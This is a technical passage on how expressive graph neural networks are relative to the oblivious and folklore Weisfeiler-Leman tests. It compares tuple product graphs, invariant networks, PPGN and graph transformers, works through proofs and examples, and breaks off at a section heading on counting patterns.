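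The network in the second half exists, but its numbers can be extremely small. *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step* (2024) observes that arguments of this kind do not specify the depth, message width or numerical precision needed when one network must work on many inputs. It also shows that, with random hash codes for the colours, one layer with messages of logarithmic length simulates one round with high probability, provided the set of available codes is large enough. The tuple product graph has $n^k$ nodes, so the message length there is proportional to $k \log n$ bits.

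The k in the theorem refers to the oblivious k-WL test, so at k = 2 message passing on the tuple product graph, which has n² nodes, distinguishes no more graphs than colour refinement on the original n nodes. Distinguishing more whole graphs than colour refinement requires k ≥ 3.

Jogl and colleagues generalise the theorem. In their definition, message passing strongly simulates a method if colour refinement on a transformed graph is at least as fine as the method after every round. The transformation must take no longer than about one round of the method and may only append the original features to its own, which rules out trivial solutions such as computing the answer beforehand and storing it as a feature. They prove that message passing strongly simulates every method that sends messages between pairs of objects and collects them in multisets, and the oblivious test is one of their eleven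 examples.

Their 2023 experiments give some idea of how replacing special layers with standard ones affects accuracy. They rebuilt three networks that work on subgraphs or rings, turning each into a transformed graph plus standard layers. With the layers of the Graph Isomorphism Network, the rebuilt versions beat the originals on six, six and five of ten molecular datasets. With the layers of a simpler graph convolutional network, each did so on only three. None of the three networks used k-tuples, so the results support the general approach but not the tuple product graph specifically.

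### What each label contributes

Without the atomic types, the product graph depends only on n and k, so a network on it cannot distinguish a graph without edges from a complete graph of the same size. A mistake that is easier to overlook is to give each tuple only the features of its k nodes. For a molecule, the input then includes the element of each atom but none of the bonds. Each tuple's input must also encode which of its entries are adjacent and which are equal.

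The edge labels also matter, because a network that uses one message function for all k labels combines all the messages into a single multiset. In the path, (a, b) and (b, a) then both receive 0.12 + 0.111 = 0.231, and they keep the same colour in every later round. This is a defect if the network has to predict something about ordered pairs, such as which of two nodes influences the other.

For whole undirected graphs and k = 2, merging the labels means the test takes more rounds but still distinguishes the same graphs. An off-diagonal pair (u, w) has exactly two neighbours of type E, (u, u) and (w, w), so after one round its colour encodes the colours of both. In the next round, (u, u) receives the colours of all pairs that contain u. Since the colour of (u, u) is already known, these determine the colours of the diagonal pairs (w, w) for all neighbours w of u. Two rounds therefore perform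 one round of colour refinement on the diagonal pairs, and oblivious 2-WL distinguishes no more graphs than colour refinement does.

For directed graphs, however, merging the edge labels can make different graphs indistinguishable. Suppose one account follows two others in the first graph, and the second graph is the same with every arrow reversed, so that two accounts follow one. We can match each pair (u, v) of the first graph with (v, u) of the second. The atomic types agree, because u points to v in the first graph exactly when v points to u in the second. The matching swaps edges labelled 1 with edges labelled 2, so once the labels are merged, the two product graphs are isomorphic and no network can distinguish them. The same argument applies to every unlabelled directed graph and its reverse. With separate labels, one round is enough to distinguish the two example graphs, because only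 the first has a diagonal pair (u, u) with two 2-neighbours in which the first entry points to the second.

The k-GNN of Morris and colleagues, which introduced this approach to machine learning, uses sets of k nodes instead of tuples to save memory. A graph with 100 nodes has 161,700 sets of three nodes, compared with one million triples. A set has no positions, so the k edge labels collapse into one, and two sets are neighbours if they share k − 1 elements. The first half of the theorem carries over to sets, because the colours of tuples with k different entries determine the colours of the sets. The second half does not, because the sums no longer show which position changed. A claim that a set-based network reaches oblivious k-WL therefore needs a separate proof.

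### The name "tensor product graph"

Some papers describe the product graph in a way that suggests a different construction. In *Graph Representational Learning*, Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) denote it by $G^{\otimes k}$, the usual symbol for a tensor power, and remark at one point that its edges follow the adjacency relationships in G. Their worked case for k = 3, however, is the tuple product graph, which joins triples that differ in one position, with any node of the graph as the replacement, and labels each edge with that position. A reader who implements the tensor power instead gets a network with different power.

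In the tensor power proper, two tuples are adjacent when their nodes at each of the k positions are adjacent in G. The table below compares the three constructions, where A is the adjacency matrix of G and the last column excludes self-loops.

| Graph on k-tuples | Two tuples are adjacent when | Matrix for k = 2 | Neighbours of a pair, 6-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuple product graph | they differ in exactly one position | J ⊗ I and I ⊗ J, kept apart | 10 |
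| tensor power | every position holds adjacent nodes | A ⊗ A | 4 |
| Cartesian power | they differ in one position, and the nodes there are adjacent | A ⊗ I + I ⊗ A | 4 |

The Cartesian power of G keeps only the edges of the tuple product graph that replace an entry with one of its neighbours in G, so it is a candidate for a network that needs less computation.

Message passing on the plain tensor power adds nothing to message passing on G. This argument and the next two are derived here directly, not taken from the literature. Suppose each tuple starts with only the labels of its entries. Then the colour of $(v_1, \ldots, v_k)$ after t rounds depends only on the colours that colour refinement gives $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ after t rounds.

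At the start this is true by assumption. For the next round, note that the neighbours of the tuple are all combinations of a neighbour of $v_1$, a neighbour of $v_2$ and so on. The number of neighbours whose entries have the colours $z_1, \ldots, z_k$ is therefore a product:

$$\left|\lbrace u\in N(v_1): c^{(t)}(u)=z_1\rbrace\right|\cdot\ldots\cdot\left|\lbrace u\in N(v_k): c^{(t)}(u)=z_k\rbrace\right|$$

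The ith factor depends only on the colour of $v_i$ after t + 1 rounds. By the induction hypothesis, the colours of a neighbour's entries determine that neighbour's tuple colour, so the colours of the $v_i$ after t + 1 rounds determine the multiset that the tuple collects. If colour refinement cannot distinguish two graphs, their tensor powers also have equal colour counts. In the running example, all 36 pairs in each graph have four neighbours, and they share one colour in every round.

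Adding atomic types makes the tensor square strictly stronger than colour refinement. Take k = 2 and a diagonal pair (v, v), where v has the neighbours x and y. The pair's neighbours in the tensor square are (x, x), (y, y), (x, y) and (y, x). In a triangle, x and y are adjacent, so (v, v) collects {E, E, A, A}. In the 6-cycle they are not, so it collects {E, E, N, N}. One round separates the two graphs, which the tuple product graph on pairs never does. The tensor square also detects everything that colour refinement can, because the neighbours of (v, v) with type E are exactly the pairs (x, x) with x adjacent to v, so message passing on the diagonal pairs alone reproduces colour refinement.

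Message passing on the tensor square is no stronger than folklore 2-WL, which can simulate each layer in two rounds. Let A be the graph's adjacency matrix, and let X be the n × n matrix that has a 1 for every pair with some colour z and 0 elsewhere. The number of neighbours with colour z that (u, v) has in the tensor square is the entry of AXA at (u, v). In the first round, folklore 2-WL counts the nodes w for which u and w are adjacent and (w, v) has colour z, which gives the entry of AX at (u, v). In the second, it adds up the entries of AX at (u, w) for all w adjacent to v, which gives the entry of AXA at (u, v).

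A general theorem leads to the same bound. Geerts and Reutter (2022), in *Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, prove that folklore k-WL separates exactly what formulas with sums and k + 1 index variables can separate. Written out, the entry of AXA is

$$\sum_x A_{ux}\left(\sum_y X_{xy}A_{yv}\right)$$

This needs only three variables, not four, because u does not occur inside the bracket and the inner sum can reuse that letter in place of y. Three variables correspond to k = 2. Neither argument shows whether the tensor square with atomic types has the full power of folklore 2-WL.

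### Extra nodes for the folklore test

Message passing on the tuple product graph matches only the oblivious test. For each node w, the folklore test needs the colours of **v**[w/1], …, **v**[w/k] together, but on this graph they arrive along k different edges, mixed with the colours for every other w. Labelling each edge with its w would make it possible to group them, but the result would then depend on how the nodes are numbered.

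Jogl and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general, because colour refinement on a transformed graph cannot match, round for round, every method that collects ordered tuples of colours. In their example, an object x receives messages from the ordered pairs (a, b) and (c, d). In the first case, a and b are squares while c and d are circles. In the second, a and d are squares while b and c are circles. The object x therefore receives (square, square) and (circle, circle) in the first case, but (square, circle) and (circle, square) in the second. If x instead has one edge from each of the four objects, then in both cases it receives a square and a circle in first position and a square and a circle in second position. The transformation cannot distinguish the cases by drawing different edges, because their definition requires it to choose the edges without using the features.

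The remedy is to add nodes in which the k colours meet before they reach the tuple, at the price of extra rounds. Pham, Palem and Rao (2020), in *A polynomial time parallel algorithm for graph isomorphism*, describe such a graph. Number the nodes of G as $w_1, \ldots, w_n$. Each tuple **x** gets two layers of auxiliary nodes:

1. For every node $w_i$ of G, add a node $u_i$ and connect it to **x**. All these nodes start with one new colour.
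2. For every $w_i$ and every position j, add a node $v_{i,j}$. Connect it to $u_i$ and to the tuple **x**[$w_i$/j]. Its starting colour is the position j.

The tuples start with their atomic types as colours. The colour of **x**[$w_i$/j] passes first to $v_{i,j}$, which attaches the position j, then to $u_i$, which collects the k colours for the same $w_i$, and finally to **x**. Three rounds of plain colour refinement, without edge labels, thus reproduce one round of the folklore test.

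In the running example with k = 2, let (u, v) be an adjacent pair and $w_i$ the third node of its triangle. The auxiliary node $u_i$ collects an A with position 1 and an A with position 2. No auxiliary node of an adjacent pair in the 6-cycle collects this combination, so message passing distinguishes the two graphs after three rounds.

The edges are undirected, so colours also flow backwards, and a proof must show that this does not make message passing on the new graph stronger than the folklore test. Pham and colleagues only sketch this step, but a symmetry argument completes it. A tuple **y** receives information backwards from each j-neighbour **y**[w/j], through that neighbour's auxiliary node for $y_j$. This auxiliary node has gathered the colours of the tuples obtained from **y**[w/j] by putting $y_j$ into some position l. If l = j, the result is **y** itself. Otherwise, it is **y**[w/l]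 with the entries in positions j and l exchanged. The folklore rule treats all positions alike, so the colour of a tuple determines the colours of its rearrangements. The stable folklore colour of **y** therefore already includes all the information that flows backwards.

Jogl and colleagues use a smaller graph for the same purpose. It has one extra node for each combination of a tuple **v** and a node w. Directed edges with labels 1 to k lead into it from **v**[w/1], …, **v**[w/k], and one edge leads from it to **v**. Two rounds then reproduce one folklore round, and nothing flows backwards. A third way is to avoid the folklore rule altogether and use the tuple product graph on (k+1)-tuples, which has the same distinguishing power. For a graph with six nodes and the power of folklore 2-WL, the sizes are:

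| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Rounds per folklore round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 684 | 1,080 | 3 |
| Jogl and colleagues | 252 | 648, directed | 2 |
| tuple product graph on triples | 216 | 1,620 | 1 |

The order changes little with size, but the gaps grow. With 100 nodes, the second graph has 3 million edges and the third has 148.5 million, unless the program replaces the edges with sums along the axes of the feature array.

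All three graphs have at least $n^{k+1}$ nodes. In the second, the extra node for **v** and w is in effect the (k+1)-tuple that lists **v** and then w, so plain message passing loses the memory saving that the folklore test gets by colouring only k-tuples. Networks built on matrix products keep that saving because they compute the sum over w directly, without storing a state for each combination of **v** and w.

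## Choosing a network for a given level

Message passing on the tuple product graph can reach any level of the oblivious test, but so can other designs, some of which need fewer tuples. All these networks keep one vector per k-tuple and differ in how they combine the vectors. Invariant graph networks use every linear map that commutes with relabelling the nodes, the Provably Powerful Graph Network multiplies matrices, and tuple transformers use attention. For folklore 2-WL, the first level above colour refinement, matrix products and one form of attention need only pairs of nodes, while the tuple product graph needs triples.

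### Invariant graph networks

An invariant graph network of order k stores its state in an array with $n^k$ cells, one for each k-tuple. It alternates linear maps on the whole array with a nonlinear function on each cell, and its last layers reduce the array to one output. The linear maps must be chosen so that renumbering the nodes before a layer gives the same result as renumbering them after it.

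For k = 2, a general linear map from one n × n matrix X to another has $n^4$ coefficients, one for each output cell (u, v) and input cell (u′, v′). Relabelling forces two coefficients to be equal whenever the same entries among u, v, u′ and v′ coincide. This leaves one free coefficient for each way of grouping the four positions into sets of equal entries, so the number of free coefficients is the Bell number Bell(4) = 15.

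Ten of the 15 coefficients apply to every output cell (u, v). They weight $X_{uv}$, $X_{vu}$, $X_{uu}$, $X_{vv}$, the row and column sums of u, the row and column sums of v, the sum of the diagonal, and the sum of all cells. The other five apply only to diagonal cells (u, u), as additional weights on $X_{uu}$, the row and column sums of u, the diagonal sum, and the total. *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) counts 17 basis functions because it includes two constant terms, one for diagonal cells and one for the rest.

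Geerts (2020), in *The expressive power of kth-order invariant graph networks*, writes the layer for general k in the form

$$L(X)_{\mathbf v}=\sum_{\mu} c_\mu \sum_{\mathbf v' :\, (\mathbf v,\mathbf v')\in\mu} X_{\mathbf v'} \;+\; b_{\tau(\mathbf v)}$$

where μ runs over the patterns of equality among the 2k entries of **v** and **v**′, and τ(**v**) is the pattern within **v** alone. With several features per cell, each $c_\mu$ becomes a weight matrix. There are Bell(2k) patterns, so the layer has 203 such matrices for k = 3 and 4,140 for k = 4.

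Maron and colleagues proved that networks of order k separate every pair of graphs that oblivious k-WL separates. Their proof uses only a few of the patterns, the identity map and the sums along each of the k axes. The simple layer on the tuple product graph uses the same operations, and its sums can also encode the k multisets of the oblivious test.

Geerts proved that order-k networks are exactly as powerful as oblivious k-WL, even though the remaining patterns give each tuple access to tuples that are not its neighbours. These extra patterns can reduce the number of layers needed, since one layer corresponds to k − 1 rounds of the test.

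At k = 2 the network therefore has only the power of colour refinement. Like the oblivious test, it cannot distinguish the 6-cycle from the two triangles, because every row and every column holds the same mix of pair types. All ten quantities above then depend only on the type of (u, v), so cells of the same type keep equal values through every layer, and each type occurs equally often in both graphs.

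An invariant network suits a task in which any linear combination of sums might matter and the designer doesn't want to choose among them. It becomes more powerful than colour refinement only at k = 3, where each layer has $n^3$ cells and 203 weight matrices. *On Transferring Transferability* notes that the standard layer does not carry over to graphs of other sizes, and fixes this by keeping only the basis functions whose operator norm, the largest factor by which they can stretch an input, stays bounded as n grows.

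### The Provably Powerful Graph Network

Maron and colleagues introduced a second design, usually abbreviated to PPGN, that reaches folklore 2-WL with an n × n array. One block applies three multi-layer perceptrons $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ to the vector of each pair separately. For each feature channel c, it then multiplies the two n × n matrices that $m_1$ and $m_2$ produce:

$$W_{uv,c}=\sum_{w\in V} m_1(X_{uw})_c\; m_2(X_{wv})_c$$

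The block outputs $m_3(X)$ and W side by side.

If $m_1$ and $m_2$ both extract the adjacency matrix $A$, their product is $A^2$, whose entry at $(u, v)$ is the number of common neighbours of $u$ and $v$. The folklore test used these counts to separate the running example.

The values of $A^2$ alone do not separate the graphs, because in both graphs the 36 entries are six 2s on the diagonal, twelve 1s and eighteen 0s. The 1s belong to adjacent pairs in the two triangles but to non-adjacent pairs in the 6-cycle. The network can detect this difference only by combining each pair's common-neighbour count with its adjacency, which is why the block passes on $m_3(X)$ as well as the product. A second block can multiply $A^2$ by $A$. The diagonal of $A^3$ sums to 12 for the two triangles and to 0 for the 6-cycle, because each triangle contributes six closed walks of length three.

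The folklore test distinguishes this pair of graphs in one round, but one block followed by a purely linear readout cannot. The readout can only sum each channel over the diagonal and over all cells, and both sums agree in the two graphs for every choice of $m_1$ and $m_2$. Applying a small perceptron to each pair of nodes after the block lets the network distinguish the graphs, since the perceptron can multiply the entries of $A$ and $A^2$ before the readout adds them. Maron and colleagues included such a perceptron in their implementation to save parameters.

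The same calculation shows why pairs suffice in general. For each colour p, let $X_p$ be the matrix with a 1 wherever a pair has colour p and 0 elsewhere. The entry of $X_pX_q$ at (u, v) counts the nodes w for which (u, w) has colour p and (w, v) has colour q. With three colours, nine such products give the whole multiset of vectors in the folklore update. The network only sums over the third node w, so it never stores a vector for the triple (u, v, w).

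For real-valued features, the proof replaces the colour matrices with products of powers of the features. For a graph with $n$ nodes and $a$ features per pair, it uses $\binom{n+2a}{2a}$ channels, which is 924 for six nodes and three features. The networks that Maron and colleagues trained had 256 or 400 channels for every graph size, so the theorem shows what the design can do with enough channels but does not guarantee that those networks can do it.

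Geerts reports the matching upper bound, which is that folklore 2-WL separates every pair of graphs that a PPGN separates. More than one matrix product per layer leaves the level unchanged, though it may separate graphs in fewer layers. For larger k, Maron and colleagues define a product of k arrays:

$$(B^1\odot\cdots\odot B^k)_{\mathbf v}=\sum_{w\in V} B^1_{\mathbf v[w/1]}\cdot\ldots\cdot B^k_{\mathbf v[w/k]}$$

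The update replaces each entry of the k-tuple in turn with the same node w, as the folklore rule does, so the network has the same expressive power as folklore k-WL.

*Chaining 2-FWL GNNs for Combinatorial Graph Alignment* (2025) simplifies the block by replacing one of the two learned factors with the identity, and proves that the power stays the same up to a constant factor in depth and width. The proof doesn't cover the normalisation step used in the paper's experiments, which subtracts a mean over all $n^2$ pairs. An implementer who adds such a step to any of these designs should check whether the original theorem still applies.

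In 2019, Maron and colleagues compared three order-2 networks on NCI1, a dataset of 4,110 chemical compounds. One used matrix products, one used the full set of linear maps, and one used both. All three fitted the training data perfectly, but the two with matrix products did better on held-out compounds. Adding the linear maps to the products made little difference.

### Transformers on tuples

A transformer is a network whose layers update each input item, called a token, using a weighted average over tokens. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens from their vectors, and the softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The obvious way to apply a transformer to the k-tuple test is to make each k-tuple a token, with its atomic type as input.

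Zhou, Yu and Wang (2024), in *On the Theoretical Expressive Power and the Design Space*, proved that this design is strictly weaker than oblivious k-WL. Two tuples with the same atomic type start with the same vector, get the same scores and average over the same collection of tokens, so their vectors stay equal in every layer. The network can therefore only compare how often each atomic type occurs, which is round 0 of the test. On unlabelled graphs with k = 2, it can use only the numbers of nodes and edges.

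The missing information is which tuples are neighbours. Giving each tuple the numbers of its nodes supplies this information, but the output may then depend on the numbering. Zhou and colleagues instead restrict the attention to k heads, where head i averages only over the n tuples that match the current one outside position i, including the current tuple itself. This is a form of message passing on the tuple product graph, and it has exactly the same distinguishing power as oblivious k-WL. Averaging usually loses information about multiplicities, but here every average is over exactly n tuples, so it determines the sum once n is known.

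Müller and Morris (2024), in *Aligning Transformers with Weisfeiler-Leman*, leave the attention unrestricted and put the information into the tokens. Their token for a tuple is

$$X(\mathbf v)=\left[X(v_1),\ldots,X(v_k)\right]W+\mathrm{atp}(\mathbf v)$$

where atp(**v**) is a learned vector for the atomic type and W is a weight matrix. The vector $X(v_i)$ contains the node's label features, its degree and a positional encoding, which is a vector describing where the node lies in the graph.

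The encoding must be node-identifying, meaning that some choice of attention weights gives each node a higher score with itself than with any other node. Head i can then sum the entries' scores over all positions except i. This sum is largest for exactly the n tuples that agree with **v** outside position i, and scaling up the scores moves almost all of the attention onto them.

An adjacency-identifying encoding makes each node's attention scores highest for exactly its neighbours. For single nodes, attention then averages over the neighbours, and the network can use the node's degree to turn the average back into a sum. For tuples, the encoding lets the network record whether the old and new nodes in a replacement are adjacent, which makes the network strictly more expressive than oblivious k-WL.

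Encodings from the graph Laplacian, the degree matrix minus the adjacency matrix, can satisfy both conditions. All n eigenvectors, taken as columns, form an orthogonal matrix U. The inner product of two rows of U is 1 if the rows belong to the same node and 0 otherwise, so the rows identify nodes. Weighting the terms of these inner products by the negated eigenvalues gives the entries of the negated Laplacian, the largest of which mark the edges.

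These encodings also add expressive power of their own. The Laplacian eigenvalues of the 6-cycle are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, and those of the two triangles are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, so a network that receives them can tell the graphs apart without using tuples. Müller and Morris prove only lower bounds for their transformers, which are therefore at least as powerful as the given level of the test and may be more powerful. A comparison with another network should give both networks the same encodings.

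### Attention that passes through a third node

The Edge Transformer needs no positional encoding. Leon Bergen, Timothy O'Donnell and Dzmitry Bahdanau designed it in 2021 for learning to combine relations, such as deriving "grandmother" from "mother" twice. Müller, Kusuma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Graph Transformers*, applied it to graphs. Its tokens are pairs of nodes, and it updates (u, v) by attending over all third nodes w:

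$$Y_{uv}=\sum_{w}\alpha_{uwv}\left(X_{uw}V_1\odot X_{wv}V_2\right),\qquad \alpha_{uwv}=\underset{w}{\mathrm{softmax}}\ \frac{(X_{uw}Q)\cdot(X_{wv}K)}{\sqrt d}$$

Here Q, K, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are weight matrices, d is the length of the vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If Q is zero, all n weights equal 1/n, and the layer computes the channel-wise matrix product of a PPGN, divided by n. With attention, the layer can also weight some third nodes more than others.

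Each token starts with the features of its two nodes and a vector that shows whether they are equal, adjacent or neither. Müller and colleagues proved that, with this input and for graphs of a fixed size n, the Edge Transformer has exactly the power of folklore 2-WL, which they call 3-WL. Networks on pairs also give a separate output for every pair, which is useful for predicting links or relations. *How simple can you go?* (2025) uses the same layer for molecular dynamics, with pairs of atoms as tokens and their distances and displacement vectors as extra input.

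The levels and the inputs that the transformers need for them are as follows:

| Level | Tokens | Input beyond labels |
|---|---|---|
| at least colour refinement | nodes | degree and an adjacency-identifying encoding |
| exactly oblivious k-WL | k-tuples, attention restricted to neighbours | atomic type |
| strictly above oblivious k-WL | k-tuples, unrestricted attention | atomic type, degree, and an encoding that identifies nodes and adjacency |
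| exactly folklore 2-WL | pairs, attention through a third node | atomic type |

Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, extend attention through an extra node to tuples of any length. For pairs, they compute the attention score from the target pair (u, v) as well as from (u, w) and (w, v), and they add the contributions of the two source pairs instead of multiplying them. For k-tuples, the layer combines the k tuples **v**[w/1], …, **v**[w/k] for each w. They prove that the network is at most as powerful as folklore k-WL, but not that it is equally powerful. On BREC, a benchmark of 400 hard graph pairs, the versions for k = 2, 3 and 4 separated exactly the pairs that the corresponding tests separate.

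Other pair transformers differ in which pairs they combine. *StrikeTwice* (2026) contrasts the Edge Transformer, which joins (u, w) to (w, v), with the Triplet Graph Transformer, which joins (u, w) to (v, w) and (w, u) to (w, v). The direction of the pairs would not matter to the folklore test, because a pair's colour determines the colour of the reversed pair, but it may still affect what a network learns easily.

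Networks on pairs also need fewer layers for long chains. Grohe's logical explanation is that two nodes are within distance 2r of each other exactly when some third node is within distance r of both. Each layer can therefore double the length of the connection that a pair's vector describes, whereas a layer of message passing along edges adds only one step.

### Bounding a new design by counting indices

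Many published layers match none of these designs. The theorem of Geerts and Reutter that bounded the tensor square gives a quick way to find an upper bound for them:

1. Write one entry of the layer's output as a formula in the adjacency matrix, the node labels and equalities between indices, joined by sums, products and any other functions.
2. Rename the indices so that as few names as possible occur. A sum may reuse a name that has no other role inside that sum.
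3. If k + 1 names remain, the network separates no more than folklore k-WL.

The functions in the formula don't affect the bound, so they can include perceptrons of any size. If every sum runs only over neighbours and every part of the formula depends on a single node, the bound is colour refinement.

Take the Edge Transformer layer. Written out in full, the attention weights turn it into a quotient of two sums:

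$$Y_{uv}=\frac{\sum_w \exp\left(s(X_{uw},X_{wv})\right)\left(X_{uw}V_1\odot X_{wv}V_2\right)}{\sum_w \exp\left(s(X_{uw},X_{wv})\right)}$$

where s is the score. The names are u, v and w. In a deeper network, $X_{uw}$ is itself the output of an earlier layer and contains its own sum over a third node, but v does not occur in that part of the formula, so the inner sum can use the name v. Three names therefore suffice at any depth. A readout that sums over u and v needs no others, and the bound is folklore 2-WL.

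The same method shows where the layer of Yu and colleagues gets its power. Suppose its attention weights are all equal. Because it adds the contributions of the two source pairs, its sum splits:

$$\sum_w \left(X_{uw}V_1+X_{wv}V_2\right)=\sum_w X_{uw}V_1+\sum_w X_{wv}V_2$$

The first sum doesn't involve v and the second doesn't involve u, so w can be renamed v in the first and u in the second. The layer then needs only two variable names, which reduces its power to that of colour refinement. Any extra power must come from the softmax, whose exponential turns a sum of scores into a product and so links (u, w) to (w, v) again.

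Renaming indices can also show that a complicated formula adds no expressive power. A layer with $A^3F$, where F holds the node features, needs only two index names, although writing out its three-step walks in full takes four. This is because $A^3F$ equals A(A(AF)), and each step uses only the current node and its neighbour. A layer that weights each edge by the number of triangles containing it needs three names. Its formula contains $A_{uv}A_{uw}A_{vw}$, where each pair of indices shares a factor, so no reordering removes an index.

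Geerts and Reutter bound the number of index names needed using treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. The graph here has a node for each index and an edge between any two indices that occur in the same factor. If it has treewidth k, k + 1 names suffice. The graph for the walk is a path, which has treewidth 1, and the graph for the triangle has treewidth 2.

For an invariant network of order k, the first count gives 2k names, k for the output tuple and k for the input tuple. But each basis function keeps some of the output indices and sums over the other indices of the input, which has only k positions. The sums can reuse the names of the output indices that aren't kept, so k names are enough. The network's power is therefore bounded by folklore (k−1)-WL, which for k ≥ 3 is equivalent to oblivious k-WL.

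Counting indices gives only an upper bound on a network's level. To show that the network reaches that level, one must also show that its layers can encode the multisets used in the test.

### From separating graphs to approximating functions

A theorem about distinguishing power guarantees that for each pair of graphs the test separates, some network in the class gives different outputs. That network may depend on the pair, whereas a user wants a single network whose outputs are close to a target function on all graphs. Geerts and Reutter show when this is possible for graphs of a fixed size n whose labels come from a closed and bounded set. If a class of networks allows two networks to run side by side and any perceptron to act on their joint output, it can approximate a continuous function arbitrarily well exactly when the function gives equal values on any two graphs that the class cannot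 separate.

The condition cannot be relaxed. If the target is 1 for connected graphs and 0 for others, a message-passing network without further input returns the same number for the 6-cycle and the two triangles, so it is off by at least 1/2 on one of them. By the same theorem, invariant networks of order k + 1 can approximate every continuous function that takes equal values on graphs folklore k-WL cannot distinguish. For k = 2, these functions include the number of triangles.

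A class is universal if it can approximate every continuous function that gives isomorphic graphs the same value. By the theorem, it must separate all non-isomorphic graphs with n nodes. As with the tests, order n is always enough for this, but no fixed k is enough for every n. For a molecule with 20 atoms, however, an array of order 20 would have about $10^{26}$ cells. Maron and colleagues say that an earlier universality proof, which uses an order polynomial in n, has little practical value for the same reason.

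Random initial features avoid the need for the large arrays. Grohe reports that message passing with randomly initialised node states can express every invariant function on graphs. The output of a single run then depends on the random numbers, so isomorphic graphs have the same distribution of outputs but can get different outputs in individual runs.

Approximation theorems, like the existence proofs for message passing, don't show that training finds suitable weights. On BREC, the Edge Transformers that Müller and colleagues trained failed on some pairs that folklore 2-WL separates. A stronger kind of theorem covers almost all weights. *Scalable Message-Passing Quantum Graph Neural Networks in the Weisfeiler-Leman Hierarchy* (Raj, Coyle and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a network that runs as a quantum circuit. The network matches the version of the test on sets of two, three or four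 nodes, provided it uses a particular input encoding and is deep enough.

| Design | Level | Vectors stored between layers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant network of order k | oblivious k-WL | $n^k$ | Bell(2k) weight matrices per layer, and no gain over colour refinement at k = 2 |
| PPGN | folklore 2-WL | $n^2$ | stores all pairs even if the graph has few edges |
| PPGN on k-tuples | folklore k-WL | $n^k$ | large arrays from k = 3 on |
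| Neighbour attention (Zhou and colleagues) | oblivious k-WL | $n^k$ | needs triples for the power that a PPGN gets from pairs |
| Tuple transformer (Müller and Morris) | above oblivious k-WL, no upper bound | $n^k$ | compares every tuple with every other, and part of its power comes from the encoding |
| Edge Transformer | folklore 2-WL | $n^2$ | a plain implementation holds $n^3$ attention weights while computing a layer |
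| FloydNet on k-tuples | at most folklore k-WL | $n^k$ | no proof that it reaches the level |

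## Working out which level a task needs

A stronger network helps only if a weaker one gives the same output for two graphs that need different answers. *Counting Small Induced Subgraphs* (2024) makes this precise using the WL dimension of a function on graphs, which is the smallest k for which folklore k-WL separates every two graphs on which the function takes different values. The task needs this level because every network below it gives the same output for some pair of graphs with different correct answers.

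In the folklore numbering, level 1 is colour refinement. Level 2 is the expressive power of a PPGN or an Edge Transformer on pairs of nodes, or of message passing on the tuple product graph of triples. To find the level a task needs, one can write the target as a logical formula or as a count of patterns. If neither works, a bound on the level for the whole class of input graphs may be enough.

### Counting the variables in a sentence

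Counting logic, which explained the shift between the oblivious and folklore numberings, also gives quick upper bounds. Folklore k-WL separates two graphs exactly when some sentence with at most k + 1 variables is true in one graph and false in the other. With E(x, y) for "x and y are adjacent", the sentence "there is a triangle" needs three variables:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\ \left(E(x,y)\wedge E(y,z)\wedge E(x,z)\right)$$

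Level 2 is therefore the lowest level that can detect triangles. Colour refinement, which is level 1, cannot separate a 6-cycle from two disjoint triangles, so no sentence with two variables can either.

A sentence may reuse a variable once its old value no longer matters, which often lowers the count. Grohe and Neuen give this example:

$$\forall x\ \neg\exists^{\ge 3}y\,\left(E(x,y)\wedge\exists^{\ge 10}x\ E(y,x)\right)$$

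The property "every node has fewer than three neighbours of degree at least 10" can be written with only two variables, x and y, because the inner counting quantifier, which checks each neighbour's degree, can reuse x. Ordinary message passing can therefore decide the property.

Three variables also suffice for distances of any length, since x is within distance r of y if it is within distance 1 of some z that is within distance r − 1 of y. *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* uses distances to find the length of the shortest cycle. If that length is an even number 2m, the following sentence is true:

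$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\left(\mathrm{dist}(x,y)=m\ \wedge\ \exists^{\ge 2}z\,\left(E(z,y)\wedge\mathrm{dist}(z,x)=m-1\right)\right)$$

Here x and y are opposite nodes of the cycle, and y has two neighbours that are one step closer to x. The sentence is false in a graph whose shortest cycle is longer than 2m, because the two routes from x to y would create a cycle of length at most 2m. With m = 2, the sentence separates the carbon skeleton of decaprismane, which has 4-cycles, from that of dodecahedrane, which has none. Colour refinement cannot separate them, so level 2 is the lowest level that can.

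A logical sentence that expresses a property gives only an upper bound on the level the property needs, and some low-level properties can't be expressed by any single sentence. For example, having an even number of nodes is a level 1 property, but expressing it takes a separate sentence for each even number. For graphs up to a fixed size, one can join these into a single long sentence.

One can prove that k + 1 variables are too few with a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator. They play on two graphs with the same number of nodes, using k + 1 pairs of pebbles. In each round, Spoiler takes a free pair of pebbles, or lifts a pair off the graphs if none is free. Duplicator then announces a one-to-one matching between the nodes of the two graphs. Spoiler puts one pebble on any node of the first graph and its partner on the matching node of the second. Spoiler wins as soon as the pebbled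 nodes of the two graphs differ in their labels, or in which of them are equal or adjacent. Spoiler can force a win exactly when folklore k-WL separates the graphs. Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth (2026), in *An Almost-tight Size Lower Bound for Bounded Treewidth Homomorphism-Distinguishability*, add that the numbers of rounds in the game and in the test differ by at most k.

With three pairs of pebbles, Spoiler wins on the two triangles and the 6-cycle. Spoiler puts the first pair on a node u of a triangle and its match u′ in the cycle, and the second on a neighbour v of u and its match v′. If v′ is not adjacent to u′, Spoiler has already won. Otherwise Spoiler puts the third pair on the last node of the triangle and its match, and wins because no node in the cycle is adjacent to both u′ and v′. With two pairs, Duplicator never loses. While one pair lies on u and u′, Duplicator matches u with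 u′, the two neighbours of u with the two neighbours of u′, and the other three nodes with the other three. Any node Spoiler picks is then adjacent to u exactly when its match is adjacent to u′.

### Counting patterns

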